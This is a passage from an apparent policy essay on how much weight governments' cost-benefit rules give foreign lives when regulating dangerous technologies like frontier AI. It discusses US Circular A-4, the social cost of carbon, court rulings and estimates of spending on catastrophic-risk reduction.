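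Druzin and colleagues reason at one point that no aim of AI development could be proportionate if it ended in human extinction. That is true if extinction is certain, but a regulator has to judge a chance of extinction. Taken literally, their reasoning would forbid any activity with the slightest chance of ending humanity, however much good it did. The ex post approach to risk has the same defect, since it treats a one in a billion chance of death as seriously as a certain death.

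The article makes a good case that states may take precautions against AI, and that a state that did nothing about a credible threat to its own people would be open to legal challenge. It doesn't show that existing law gives foreigners an enforceable claim against the host state. The older duty of due diligence towards other states is a more promising basis for such a claim, because Canada's duty in the smelter case did not depend on whether the American farmers were within its jurisdiction.

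### If a rival would build it anyway

The host may reply that regulating the company would save nobody, because a company in a rival country would build the same technology a year later. If so, it seems pointless to blame the host for a danger the world would face anyway.

This reply works better for a bystander than for a participant. If a drowning man is certain to die whatever we do, we have no duty to swim out to him. But a shopkeeper who sells a rifle to a man planning to shoot his wife can't excuse himself by pointing out that the shop next door stocks the same rifle. Barry and Øverland similarly hold that if a rich country invades a poor one and destroys its economy, it kills the people who die as a result, even if a second rich country would have invaded in its place. So a host that subsidises the company, or strikes down local safety rules, can't deny its involvement by pointing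 to the rival. It would have to argue that its involvement is justified.

Barry and Øverland allow that the first invader might have a justification it would otherwise lack if the second would have been worse, because it brings about the lesser of two evils. The host state could likewise say that its own company is careful and the rival's is reckless. To assess that claim, we need to know how likely the rival is to go ahead and how dangerous its version would be.

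Suppose the rival will build the technology only if the host bans it, and would then have a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. If its version is as dangerous as the host's, the ban cuts the expected death toll from 820,000 to 492,000, preventing 328,000 deaths. If the rival's version is twice as dangerous, the expected toll under the ban is 984,000, so the ban adds 164,000 deaths. The expected toll is the same under both policies when the rival's version is about 1.7 times as dangerous as the host's. A minister who wants to use the defence should be able to say why she thinks the rival would succeed and why its engineers would be so much more careless.

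If the rival will go ahead whatever the host does, the defence fails for a simpler reason. Permitting the host's company leaves the world facing two dangerous companies instead of one, and stopping it would remove about half the danger.

The defence also applies mainly to bans. If six months of tests would make the company's technology safe and the rival is two years behind, the tests would not let the rival catch up. If the rival is three months behind, they might, but the host could try shortening the tests or paying for more inspectors before abandoning them. The host can also stop subsidising the company without stopping the company's work, which would at least end that part of the host's contribution to the risk.

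Suppose the rival's government says the same thing about the host. Each may be right that the other would go ahead, but if both let their companies continue for that reason, everyone else faces a danger for which neither government accepts responsibility. The excuse depends on the other government's refusal to stop, so a government that sincerely relies on it should want that refusal to end. It should offer to restrain its own company if the rival does the same, and to let inspectors check. If the rival refuses or cheats, the host would have a much better case for carrying on. But a host that rejects international controls in principle can't also claim that it has no choice because those controls don't exist.

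## Which lives official cost-benefit rules count

An American official who drafts a safety rule for a dangerous technology follows White House budget office instructions on whose gains and losses to include in her main calculation, so she doesn't choose the weight on foreign lives herself. Economists say a person has standing in a cost-benefit analysis if the analyst counts what happens to him. (In court, standing means the right to bring a case.) Someone without standing has a w of 0 in that analysis.

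Domestic-only accounting counts only effects on a country's citizens and residents, while global accounting counts those on everyone. Under American guidance, a Ghanaian student in Ohio counts as a resident and an American teacher in Accra counts as a citizen, but the teacher's Ghanaian pupils do not count.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the budget office, reviews important federal regulations before agencies issue them. President Trump extended OIRA review to independent agencies in 2025 (Graham and Noe, *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, 2026). A licensing rule for frontier AI would therefore probably pass through OIRA even if Congress put an independent commission in charge of licensing.

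### The American rules from 2003 to 2026

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the budget office's main instructions, agencies were to focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States and report any effects beyond the country's borders separately. If the United States were the host in the running example, its regulator would put 34,000 expected deaths in the main analysis and 786,000 in a separate one.

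The Biden administration replaced this version in November 2023. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) kept the domestic focus "in many circumstances" but allowed agencies to put foreigners living abroad in the main analysis in certain contexts. It gave four examples:

- Effects on foreigners are a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate.
- They are a useful stand-in for national interests, such as security or diplomacy, that the analysis would otherwise miss.
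- Regulating a cross-border harm according to its global effects could persuade other countries to regulate it too.
- Domestic or international law requires or supports a global count.

The first three are reasons to count foreigners for the sake of Americans. Only the fourth could give foreigners standing in their own right, and only if some other law supports it. The list was not meant to be complete, so an agency could have argued that 786,000 expected deaths abroad were reason enough to count those deaths, but it would have had to make that argument itself.

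The 2023 version also generally required agencies that counted benefits to foreigners to count foreigners' costs. For example, an agency that counted the lives a safety rule saved abroad also had to count the harm to foreign patients if the rule delayed a cure. A footnote on catastrophes advised agencies to consider long-run effects on future generations as well as the immediate victims, but it did not mention foreigners. The guidance therefore gave agencies a firmer basis for counting future Americans than for counting foreigners alive today.

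On 31 January 2025, Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 version of its cost-benefit guidance and reinstate the 2003 one. The same order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), also requires agencies to name ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it caps the total cost of new regulations. The cap applies regardless of the benefits to anyone, so a safety rule might exceed it even if it saved thousands of Americans. The order exempts regulations related to national security, and that exemption might cover some rules on frontier AI.

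In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, issued stricter instructions for greenhouse gases in memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025). He told agencies to analyse these emissions only as far as a statute plainly requires. When they do, they should consider only domestic effects unless the law requires otherwise, and they should not put a money value on the harm. Clark expected the cases that need such a value to be "few to none". The memorandum covers only greenhouse gases, so a rule on engineered viruses or AI would come under the 2003 circular, which still lets an agency report foreign deaths separately.

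These were still the rules in 2026. In March, Graham and Noe treated the return to the 2003 circular as complete. In November, Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, reported a proposal to exempt tax and transfer rules from OIRA's cost-benefit requirement. There would be no need for an exemption if the requirement had lapsed.

But even when people have standing, an agency might not put a money value on their lives. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop giving a money value to the health benefits of certain air pollution limits while it looked for better methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The EPA still planned to estimate the pollution avoided. The health benefits go largely to Americans, so some domestic deaths now have no money value either.

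### What a ton of carbon costs, and to whom

Climate change is the main reason American agencies have argued about standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. The social cost of carbon is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. A ton does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and most of that damage falls outside the United States, so the figure depends heavily on whether agencies count harm abroad.

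News reports often give the cost as about $5 under the first Trump administration and $190 under Biden. It is tempting to conclude that one government cared 38 times as much about foreigners as the other, but the two administrations also used different discount rates and different models. The table compares estimates for a ton emitted in 2030, in 2020 dollars. (The $190 is EPA's central figure for a ton emitted in 2020.)

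| Estimate | Whose losses it includes | Discount rate | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration, 2019 | United States | 7% | about $1 |
| First Trump administration, 2019 | United States | 3% | about $9 |
| Biden's interagency group, 2021 | World | 3% | $62 |
| Biden's interagency group, 2021 | World | 2.5% | $89 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 2.5% | $140 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 2% | $230 |
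| EPA, 2023 | World | 1.5% | $380 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) explains that Trump's EPA used models and assumptions similar to those of the interagency group, but counted only domestic harm. Counting foreign harm therefore explains almost all of the roughly sevenfold increase from $9 to $62, with the discount rate held at 3 per cent. The further increase from $62 to EPA's central figure of $230 comes from a lower discount rate, which multiplies the cost by about 2.4, and newer models, which multiply it by another 1.6.

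On this comparison, standing matters most. But if we start from the $1 estimate, the discount rate matters more, because moving from 7 per cent to 3 per cent multiplies the cost by about eight even when only domestic harm is counted. Climate damage builds up over centuries, so a high discount rate removes most of it from the estimate, for Americans and foreigners alike. For a danger that could materialise next year, the discount rate would matter little, and standing would account for nearly all of the difference between two governments' estimates.

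The share of the harm that falls on the United States is uncertain. In 2010 the interagency group suggested 7 to 23 per cent, a range it described as speculative. In one climate model, the American share was 7 to 10 per cent. The upper figure of the range was the country's share of world income at the time, which would be its share of the damage if every country lost the same fraction of its income. Applied to a cost of $190, the range gives a domestic cost of $13 to $44.

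The 2023 circular defended using only the global figure for carbon. It reported a finding by the budget office and the interagency group that nobody could separate the domestic harm in a practical and reasonably accurate way, because the available models left out too much of the harm to Americans. For example, a drought abroad can raise food prices in Chicago. Graham and Noe find it implausible that nobody could provide even a rough domestic estimate, given how uncertain the global estimate is. They seem to be right, because an agency that can publish a global range from $140 to $380 can also publish a wide domestic one. A wide range would be a reason to use the domestic figure cautiously, but not to leave it out.

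In the running example, the host has 34,000 of the 820,000 expected deaths, a domestic share of about 4 per cent. That share is below the whole range for carbon because climate damage includes property and income, and Americans own and earn more than most people. For a danger that kills people at the same rate everywhere, counting only domestic deaths leaves out 96 per cent of the victims.

### A global count can still discount foreigners

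Global accounting gives every foreigner standing, but it doesn't necessarily set w at 1. To compare deaths with costs, agencies use the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 100,000 workers would give up $100 a year to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying at work, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

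Poorer people can afford to pay less for safety. Viscusi points out in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that EPA's 2022 analysis of carbon used the American value for deaths in the United States but adjusted the value for deaths in other countries to their incomes. If the value falls in proportion to income, someone in a country with a tenth of American income counts for a tenth as much as an American. If average income abroad is a fifth of the host country's, a regulator using this method would count the 786,000 foreign deaths as 157,200 domestic ones. Adding the 34,000 domestic deaths would bring the total to 191,200, much more than if foreign deaths were ignored but less than a quarter of the 820,000 deaths overall.

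Adjusting the value placed on preventing a death to income is defensible when people pay for their own safety. If Ghana spent as much to prevent each road death as the United States does, it might have nothing left for clinics. But in the running example the host's citizens pay for the tests, so a Ghanaian's income has no obvious bearing on how much the host should do to avoid endangering her.

Agencies don't adjust the value of a life for income within the United States. They use one average value for all Americans, which Viscusi says is 1.9 times what a worker at the tenth percentile of income would get if the value depended on income. An agency that counts foreign lives but adjusts for the low income of a shopkeeper in Accra, and not for that of a janitor in Detroit, is still discounting by residence.

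### The case for counting only Americans

Viscusi's first argument for making domestic benefits the main figure is legal. Statutes often direct an agency to benefit "the Nation", and an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. This is a good reason for officials to follow such statutes, but not for Congress to write them that way. Some American statutes also look beyond the country's borders. The National Environmental Policy Act instructs agencies to recognise the worldwide character of environmental problems, and one section of the Clean Air Act lets EPA act against pollution that endangers another country if that country gives the United States similar rights.

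He also argues that American policy should reflect the preferences of American citizens, who haven't asked their government to maximise the world's welfare. They pay for its regulations through taxes and prices and can vote it out if it wastes their money. An agency that used only a global figure could make them pay $100 to avoid $19 of harm to themselves without telling them that most of the benefit went abroad. In 2016 Viscusi, Graham and Susan Dudley, who had run OIRA under George W. Bush, signed a letter in *Science* titled "Social Cost of Carbon: Domestic Duty".

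Viscusi doesn't give foreign lives zero weight, because he counts Americans' concern for foreigners as a benefit to Americans. If Americans would together pay half as much to prevent a foreigner's death as to prevent an American's, foreign deaths would enter the analysis at half weight. Foreigners would have no standing of their own and would count only as much as Americans cared about them.

This seems about right for aid, since taxpayers can reasonably decide how generous to be. It is much less convincing for harm, since a man who dumps solvent into a stream owes the family downstream just as much even if he dislikes them.

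None of this justifies withholding the global figure. Viscusi wants agencies to report it when appropriate, as with climate change. Graham and Noe expect future guidance to require both domestic and global figures for climate rules and to let officials decide how much weight to give each.

Publishing both the domestic and global figures would show citizens what they are paying for, but someone would still have to choose between them in disputed cases. If safety tests cost the equivalent of 300,000 deaths, they cost nearly nine times what they are worth by the domestic figure and much less than they are worth by the global one. The 2003 circular gives the domestic figure an initial advantage.

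### Reciprocity and spillovers

The best-known argument for global accounting also appeals to American interests. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University's law school, has argued for years that if the United States counts the harm its emissions do abroad, other countries are more likely to count the harm that theirs do to Americans. (Richard Revesz, who helped to found the institute, ran OIRA when it issued the 2023 circular. Graham and Noe held posts there under Bush and admit that they may be biased in favour of practices they helped to establish.)

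Suppose a ton of carbon does $190 of harm worldwide, a tenth of it in the United States, and avoiding the ton costs Americans $100. An agency that counts only domestic harm would allow the emission, because it does Americans only $19 of harm. An agency that counts global harm would prevent it, at a net loss to Americans of $81. If the American example led other countries to cut their own emissions, each ton they avoided would save Americans $19. The policy would then pay for itself once other countries had avoided about 4.3 tons for each ton avoided in the United States. If the American share of the harm were 23 per cent, about 1.3 tons would be enough.

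Other countries emit several tons for every American one, so a response of that size is possible, but it is much harder to establish whether it happens. Canada has used American global estimates in its own analyses, which suggests that governments notice one another's methods, but a government can copy a method without cutting its emissions further. Commenting on the 2023 draft in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, Blomquist accepts that a global figure could make international agreements more likely but calls the gain uncertain, since it depends on negotiation and compliance. The Congressional Research Service reports similar doubts among those who favour a domestic figure.

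Harm abroad also affects Americans directly. The 2023 circular told agencies to include effects on citizens living overseas, on government property there and on American strategic interests. A domestic-only analysis should include these effects too, so they are a reason to measure domestic harm more carefully rather than to give foreigners standing.

Reciprocity is a weaker reason to count foreign lives when regulating a dangerous technology than when regulating carbon. Ghana can promise to emit less carbon, but it has no frontier laboratory to restrain. If Ghanaians count only because their government can offer something in return, an analysis of the technology would exclude them.

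Of the three arguments for global accounting, only the third supports counting foreigners for their own sake, regardless of what Americans get in return. The usual remedy for an externality such as pollution is to make the polluter take the whole cost into account. Leaving out most of the people who bear that cost because they live abroad defeats the purpose.

### What the 2023 reviewers advised

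The budget office had nine academics review a draft of the 2023 circular. Blomquist (2025), in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, concludes that they mostly thought its changes on scope, the discount rate and giving extra weight to poorer people were ill-advised. He acknowledges that he was one of the nine and that he chose the quotations he used to summarise the others. He himself advised that the main analysis should cover only citizens and residents within the country's borders.

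Viscusi, another of the nine, agreed that American benefits should come first. The draft said it was "generally appropriate" to report them separately when the main analysis was global, but he wanted agencies to always do so. The final version kept the word "generally" and allowed an exception where an agency couldn't separate the domestic effects in a practical and reasonably accurate way. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the final version also kept the global point of view in some cases.

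Blomquist's summary doesn't show that all nine economists wanted to ignore foreigners. Three of the reviewers, William Pizer, Joseph Aldy and Kenneth Gillingham, co-wrote a 2014 article in *Science* that Graham and Noe quote as finding "compelling reasons to focus on a global" cost of carbon, some of them moral. A reviewer could hold that view and still object that the draft gave agencies too much freedom to choose between the global and domestic figures. A fourth reviewer, Cordes, still thinks the 2003 version needs revising, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

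Viscusi also advised agencies to report results at several discount rates, partly so that an administration with a different outlook could still use them. The same reasoning supports publishing both a domestic and a global figure. Viscusi thinks any Republican administration would probably have revoked the 2023 circular, because its changes mostly made it easier for regulations to pass a cost-benefit test. If an agency always published both figures, a new administration would have less to reverse.

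### The court rulings

In 2008 a federal appeals court in California considered new fuel economy standards for light trucks. The transport agency had given no value to reducing carbon emissions because estimates varied so widely. The court held that this was arbitrary because none of the plausible estimates was zero. Agencies began using a social cost of carbon after this ruling.

Clark's 2025 memorandum again gives uncertainty as the reason not to price emissions. Clark notes that OIRA and EPA know of no Supreme Court decision that requires a price. If an appeals court does require one, Clark tells agencies to consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow an appeals court's reasoning in other cases. This leaves the government room to resist the 2008 ruling.

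The main appeals court decision on counting global effects is *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016). Makers of commercial refrigerators complained that the department had counted the worldwide benefits of its efficiency standards but only the national costs, although the statute referred to "national" energy conservation. The court upheld the standards. It accepted that saving energy at home has effects abroad and noted that the manufacturers hadn't identified any foreign costs the department had overlooked.

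In 2020, in *California v. Bernhardt*, a federal judge in California struck down the Interior Department's repeal of limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land. The department had justified the repeal partly with an estimate that counted only domestic harm. The judge concluded that the department had discarded the best available science and ignored damage abroad that would in turn affect Americans. Her ruling protected foreigners mostly because their losses would affect the United States.

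In February 2022, a federal judge in Louisiana stopped the Biden administration from using its interagency group's estimates of the harm from greenhouse gas emissions. He agreed with a group of states that the president had contradicted Congress by making agencies consider global effects. An appeals court suspended his order a month later and eventually dismissed the case because the states hadn't shown that the estimates had injured them. It never decided whether the judge was right about global effects.

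Federal courts have allowed an agency to count foreigners and have once faulted an agency for leaving them out, but no appeals court has held that foreigners must count for their own sake. Future cases may depend more on the wording of each statute, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Graham and Noe think this makes careful cost-benefit analysis more important, because judges will look for the best reading of the statute and for a reasoned decision that considers every relevant factor. An agency that wanted to count 786,000 expected deaths abroad would have a stronger case if Congress had told it to protect people everywhere than if the statute mentioned only the American public.

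### The British approach

The UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for judging government proposals, has taken a similar approach. The 2003 edition told officials to quantify effects on people outside the UK separately, where this was reasonable and might change the conclusion. It added that a proposal should generally not go ahead if it had a net benefit overall but a net cost to the UK. This went further than the American circular of the same year by telling officials what to do when the overall and national results conflicted. A British regulator in the host's position would normally have had to reject the tests that imposed a loss equivalent to 300,000 deaths.

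British officials value carbon emissions without deciding who has standing. Under guidance from 2021, they value a ton at what it costs to meet the country's emissions targets, which gave £241 for a ton emitted in 2020, so they don't need to estimate the damage or ask where it falls. But Parliament had to decide how strict the targets should be, and justifying a target requires some view of whose losses matter.

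A legislature could regulate a dangerous technology in the same way. It could cap the chance of a worldwide disaster that any one company may create, and the regulator could look for the cheapest way to stay below that cap. The regulator would not have to decide how much weight to give foreign lives, because the legislators would have already decided, perhaps without noticing, when they set the cap.

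### Deaths caused and deaths not prevented

None of these rules distinguishes between foreigners a government helps to kill and those it fails to save, because the rules classify effects by who bears them, regardless of how the effects came about.

Part of the reason is how analysts measure benefits. The 2023 circular generally compared a regulation with a baseline, a forecast of the world without the regulation. If a laboratory would otherwise kill 1,000 people abroad, their survival appears as a benefit of regulating it, just as the survival of 1,000 people abroad who would otherwise die of malaria appears as a benefit of sending them bed nets. The two benefits are equal under global accounting, and both are zero in the main analysis under domestic-only accounting.

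The method works no better for deregulation, since agencies must also weigh costs and benefits when they repeal a rule. Suppose an agency abolishes the safety tests that have kept a company's technology harmless, and this adds 786,000 expected deaths abroad. Under the 2003 circular, the main analysis would leave out those deaths, just as it would if they resulted from the agency refusing a request for medicine. Miller would allow some priority for compatriots in refusing the medicine, but none in abolishing the tests if doing so violated foreigners' rights. An official can't make this distinction by choosing between domestic-only and global accounting.

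An analyst could add a note on which of the foreign deaths would come from activities that the government licenses, subsidises or shields from lawsuits. The 2003 circular neither prevents nor requires this.

The 2023 version came closest to drawing the distinction, though only indirectly, by letting agencies count global effects where international law supported it. The duty of due diligence covers harm that comes from a state's own territory but doesn't oblige the state to rescue foreigners from other dangers. An agency relying on this duty could have counted the laboratory's victims in its main analysis and the malaria victims in a separate one.

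## How much protection a domestic-only count already justifies

An American official who must exclude foreign deaths from her main analysis can still count American ones. If a rule's benefits to citizens alone justify its cost, a realist and a cosmopolitan should both support it, even if they disagree about w. How much this argument can justify depends on how many rules pass that test.

### A programme that pays for itself at home

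In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask how much the United States should spend to prevent nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and count only American lives in their main calculation. They do not rely on a well-known argument for spending more, which is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living, because they think it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk.

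"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in that period, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each person would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. An American's chance of dying this way in the next decade is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents.

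The programme they propose includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. The items they price come to about $320 billion over ten years, of which AI accounts for at most $10 billion, and they round the total up to $400 billion. They assume that the whole programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans then follows in four steps:

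1. Each American's chance of dying falls by five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The programme therefore passes the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. About 80 per cent of the years of life it saves would go to Americans alive today, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, about 20 times the cost.

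On the cautious assumptions, the programme would also save about 4.8 million foreigners, or more than 26 for every American saved. Shulman and Thornley call this an additional reason to fund it, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Even a government that gave foreign lives no weight (w = 0) would protect these people as a side effect of protecting its own.

### Ord's objections

The result depends more directly on the 0.1 percentage point cut in risk than on the 17 per cent figure, although the 17 per cent figure is easier to attack. The programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is a thirtieth of the risk Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove a third of it to break even. Shulman and Thornley admit that they don't have room to defend the size of the cut in full.

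The evidence is better for the pandemic measures. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year to the United States, which is more than the measures would cost. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

Ord doubts that the calculation would justify a programme of this size. He points out that officials should judge each part separately, and if the whole programme only just passes, its least effective parts probably fail. Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should deal with this, but replied that every part might well pass on less cautious assumptions. One of the paper's examples supports Ord's point. Suppose an engineered pathogen poses a 1 per cent risk, and that safer laboratories and an early-warning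 system would each halve it. The first measure a government adopts removes half a percentage point of risk, but the second removes only a quarter of a point.

Ord also objects that the argument doesn't work for smaller countries. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and, by his estimate, values a statistical life at about a fifth as much, so the same programme would bring Britain about 1/25 of the benefit. Even the most favourable benefit-to-cost ratio, 20 to 1, would fall to about 0.8 to 1. Thornley answers that countries could share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but worth the cost for a coalition. Ord replies that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when they benefit everyone.

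Finally, Ord says that cost-benefit analysts usually disapprove of large spending decisions that rest on speculative estimates. Thornley replies that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is true, but officials have no past catastrophes to compare this estimate with, so they have little way of telling whether it is unbiased.

### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does a similar calculation for AI alone. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that 4 per cent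 was the right amount.

The best amount to spend also depends on whether the spending works. If s is the share of GDP that goes on reducing the risk, Jones finds that at the best level of spending

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. If we use low figures for all three inputs, with effectiveness at 0.01, the risk at 1 per cent and the value of life at 180 years, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

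His full model gives a much larger answer. It assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the next decade. It also assumes that no amount of money could remove half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. The model counts only the person's own life. Adding a single future generation as large as the present one raises the recommended spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

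Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges for the assumptions himself, so the average is only as reliable as his guesses. He told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

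The optimal spending in Jones's model is zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent and his other main assumptions hold. Each person's risk in the running example is a tenth of that. But Jones assumes that reducing the risk is very expensive. A safety rule that cost $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, and halved the danger would be far more effective than anything in his main case. So a country might be right to reject a huge research programme and still adopt a strict rule for one company.

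### The weight at which a rule passes

Suppose the host government in the running example is considering a rule that would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The rule would save an expected 17,000 lives at home and 393,000 abroad. Assume the government values a statistical life at $13 million, slightly more than American agencies did in 2021.

The 17,000 domestic lives are then worth $221 billion. A rule that costs $100 billion passes easily even if w is 0, while one that costs $500 billion fails unless foreign lives count for something. To find out how much they must count, let C be the cost, V the value per life, D the lives saved at home and F the lives saved abroad. The rule passes if

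V × (D + w × F) ≥ C

Dividing by V, subtracting D and dividing by F gives the lowest weight at which it passes:

w = (C/V − D) / F

For the $500 billion rule, C/V is about 38,460 lives. Subtracting the 17,000 at home leaves 21,460, and dividing by the 393,000 abroad gives about 0.055. The rule passes if the government values 18 foreigners' lives at least as much as one citizen's. Cosmopolitans would accept it, and so would most statists, since rejecting it requires an extraordinarily steep discount on foreign lives.

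A negative answer means the rule passes on domestic lives alone, and an answer above 1 means it fails even if everyone counts equally, which in this example happens when the rule costs more than $5.33 trillion. Between $221 billion and $5.33 trillion, the decision depends on w. Someone who sets w at 0.1 would pay up to about $730 billion, so he and a cosmopolitan would both support the $500 billion rule, but only the cosmopolitan would support one that cost $1 trillion.

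A government with several options should apply the formula to each extra step, for the reason Ord gives. Suppose one rule would halve the risk for $100 billion and a stricter rule would eliminate it for $500 billion. Compared with doing nothing, the stricter rule passes if w is at least 0.006. But moving from the first rule to the stricter one costs an extra $400 billion and saves only another 17,000 citizens and 393,000 foreigners, so that step passes only if w is at least 0.035. A government that sets w at 0.02 should therefore choose the cheaper rule.

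### Small countries and dangers abroad

The table shows the lowest weight at which each rule passes in three situations. In the second, the host has only 10 million people, but each rule saves as many lives in total as in the first. In the third, the danger falls entirely on foreigners, as with the crop-destroying fungus.

| Situation | Lives saved at home | Lives saved abroad | Lowest w for a $100 billion rule | Lowest w for a $500 billion rule |
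|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of 340 million | 17,000 | 393,000 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Host of 10 million | 500 | 409,500 | 0.018 | 0.093 |
| Danger only abroad | 0 | 393,000 | 0.020 | 0.098 |

The small country's 500 lives are worth only $6.5 billion, so almost any expensive rule would fail a domestic-only count there, even though its citizens face the same danger as the large country's. The weights it would need to give foreign lives to justify such rules are still low, but a $100 billion rule would cost each of its citizens $10,000, compared with about $290 in the large country.

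If the cost instead shrinks in proportion to the population, the $500 billion rule costs $14.7 billion. The small country then needs a w of only about 0.0015 to justify the rule, which means counting one citizen as much as about 650 foreigners. It still rejects the rule if w is 0. So for small hosts, the important disagreement is often between giving foreigners no weight and giving them a very small one.

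When the danger falls only abroad, a government with a w of 0 would reject even a $1 million inspection that saved 393,000 people.

### What citizens would pay to protect foreigners

Viscusi's proposal to count Americans' concern for foreigners requires a way to measure that concern. One measure is altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would give up to protect others or to honour a moral commitment. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that agencies should include it because people are worse off when something they care about suffers. American regulators have occasionally done this. In a rule to reduce prison rape, they cited a survey which found that people outside prison would pay over $300,000 to prevent one case.

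Rowell and Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, recommend basing the default value of foreign lives on how much Americans want foreigners to stay alive. Dana (2010), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, wants to add this value to domestic analyses of climate change. One worry is that an analysis could count the same life twice, by including both a foreigner's interest in staying alive and an American's wish that she does. Dana answers that this doesn't happen in a domestic analysis, because it leaves out the foreigner's own interest.

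Shulman and Thornley would use altruistic willingness to pay to justify funding refuges, shelters where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save too few people alive today to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if each American would give $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. One objection is that people who care about others also care about what those others pay, so the two concerns cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for the refuges. The same reply works for foreigners in the running example, because the host's citizens pay for the rule.

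However, this method may not justify the $500 billion rule. The rule costs $279 billion more than it is worth to citizens for their own safety, so the host's 340 million people would each have to pay about $820 more out of concern for foreigners. The protection each citizen gets is worth $650 to her. Even though w is only 0.055, there are so many foreigners that citizens would have to pay more for foreigners' safety than for their own.

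Citizens' unwillingness to pay $820 wouldn't show that foreign lives are worth less than 0.055 of domestic ones. Posner and Sunstein point out that people may offer little for any one cause because their budgets are limited. A family with $200 to spare can't offer $820 for anyone's life. Posner and Sunstein also note that Americans' willingness to pay to prevent atrocities abroad doesn't capture the full value of preventing them. The method measures only what foreigners' survival is worth to citizens and leaves out what it is worth to the foreigners themselves.

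### When the probability matters more

Another disputed number often matters more than w, the weight given to foreign lives. Suppose a $500 billion rule would halve the risk of disaster. If the chance of disaster without the rule is above about 1 in 440, the rule passes a cost-benefit test that counts only domestic lives. If the chance is below about 1 in 10,700, the rule fails even with w at 1. The philosophical disagreement over w changes the decision only when the chance is between these two figures.

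In the earlier case of divided experts, one group put the chance at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in a million. Both figures lie outside this range, so a minister who accepted either wouldn't need to settle the value of w. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American's risk over the next decade from all three dangers together is about a hundred times the risk in the running example. If those figures are right, a domestic-only count supports nearly any affordable measure that removes a substantial part of the danger.

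### The limits of valuing mass death

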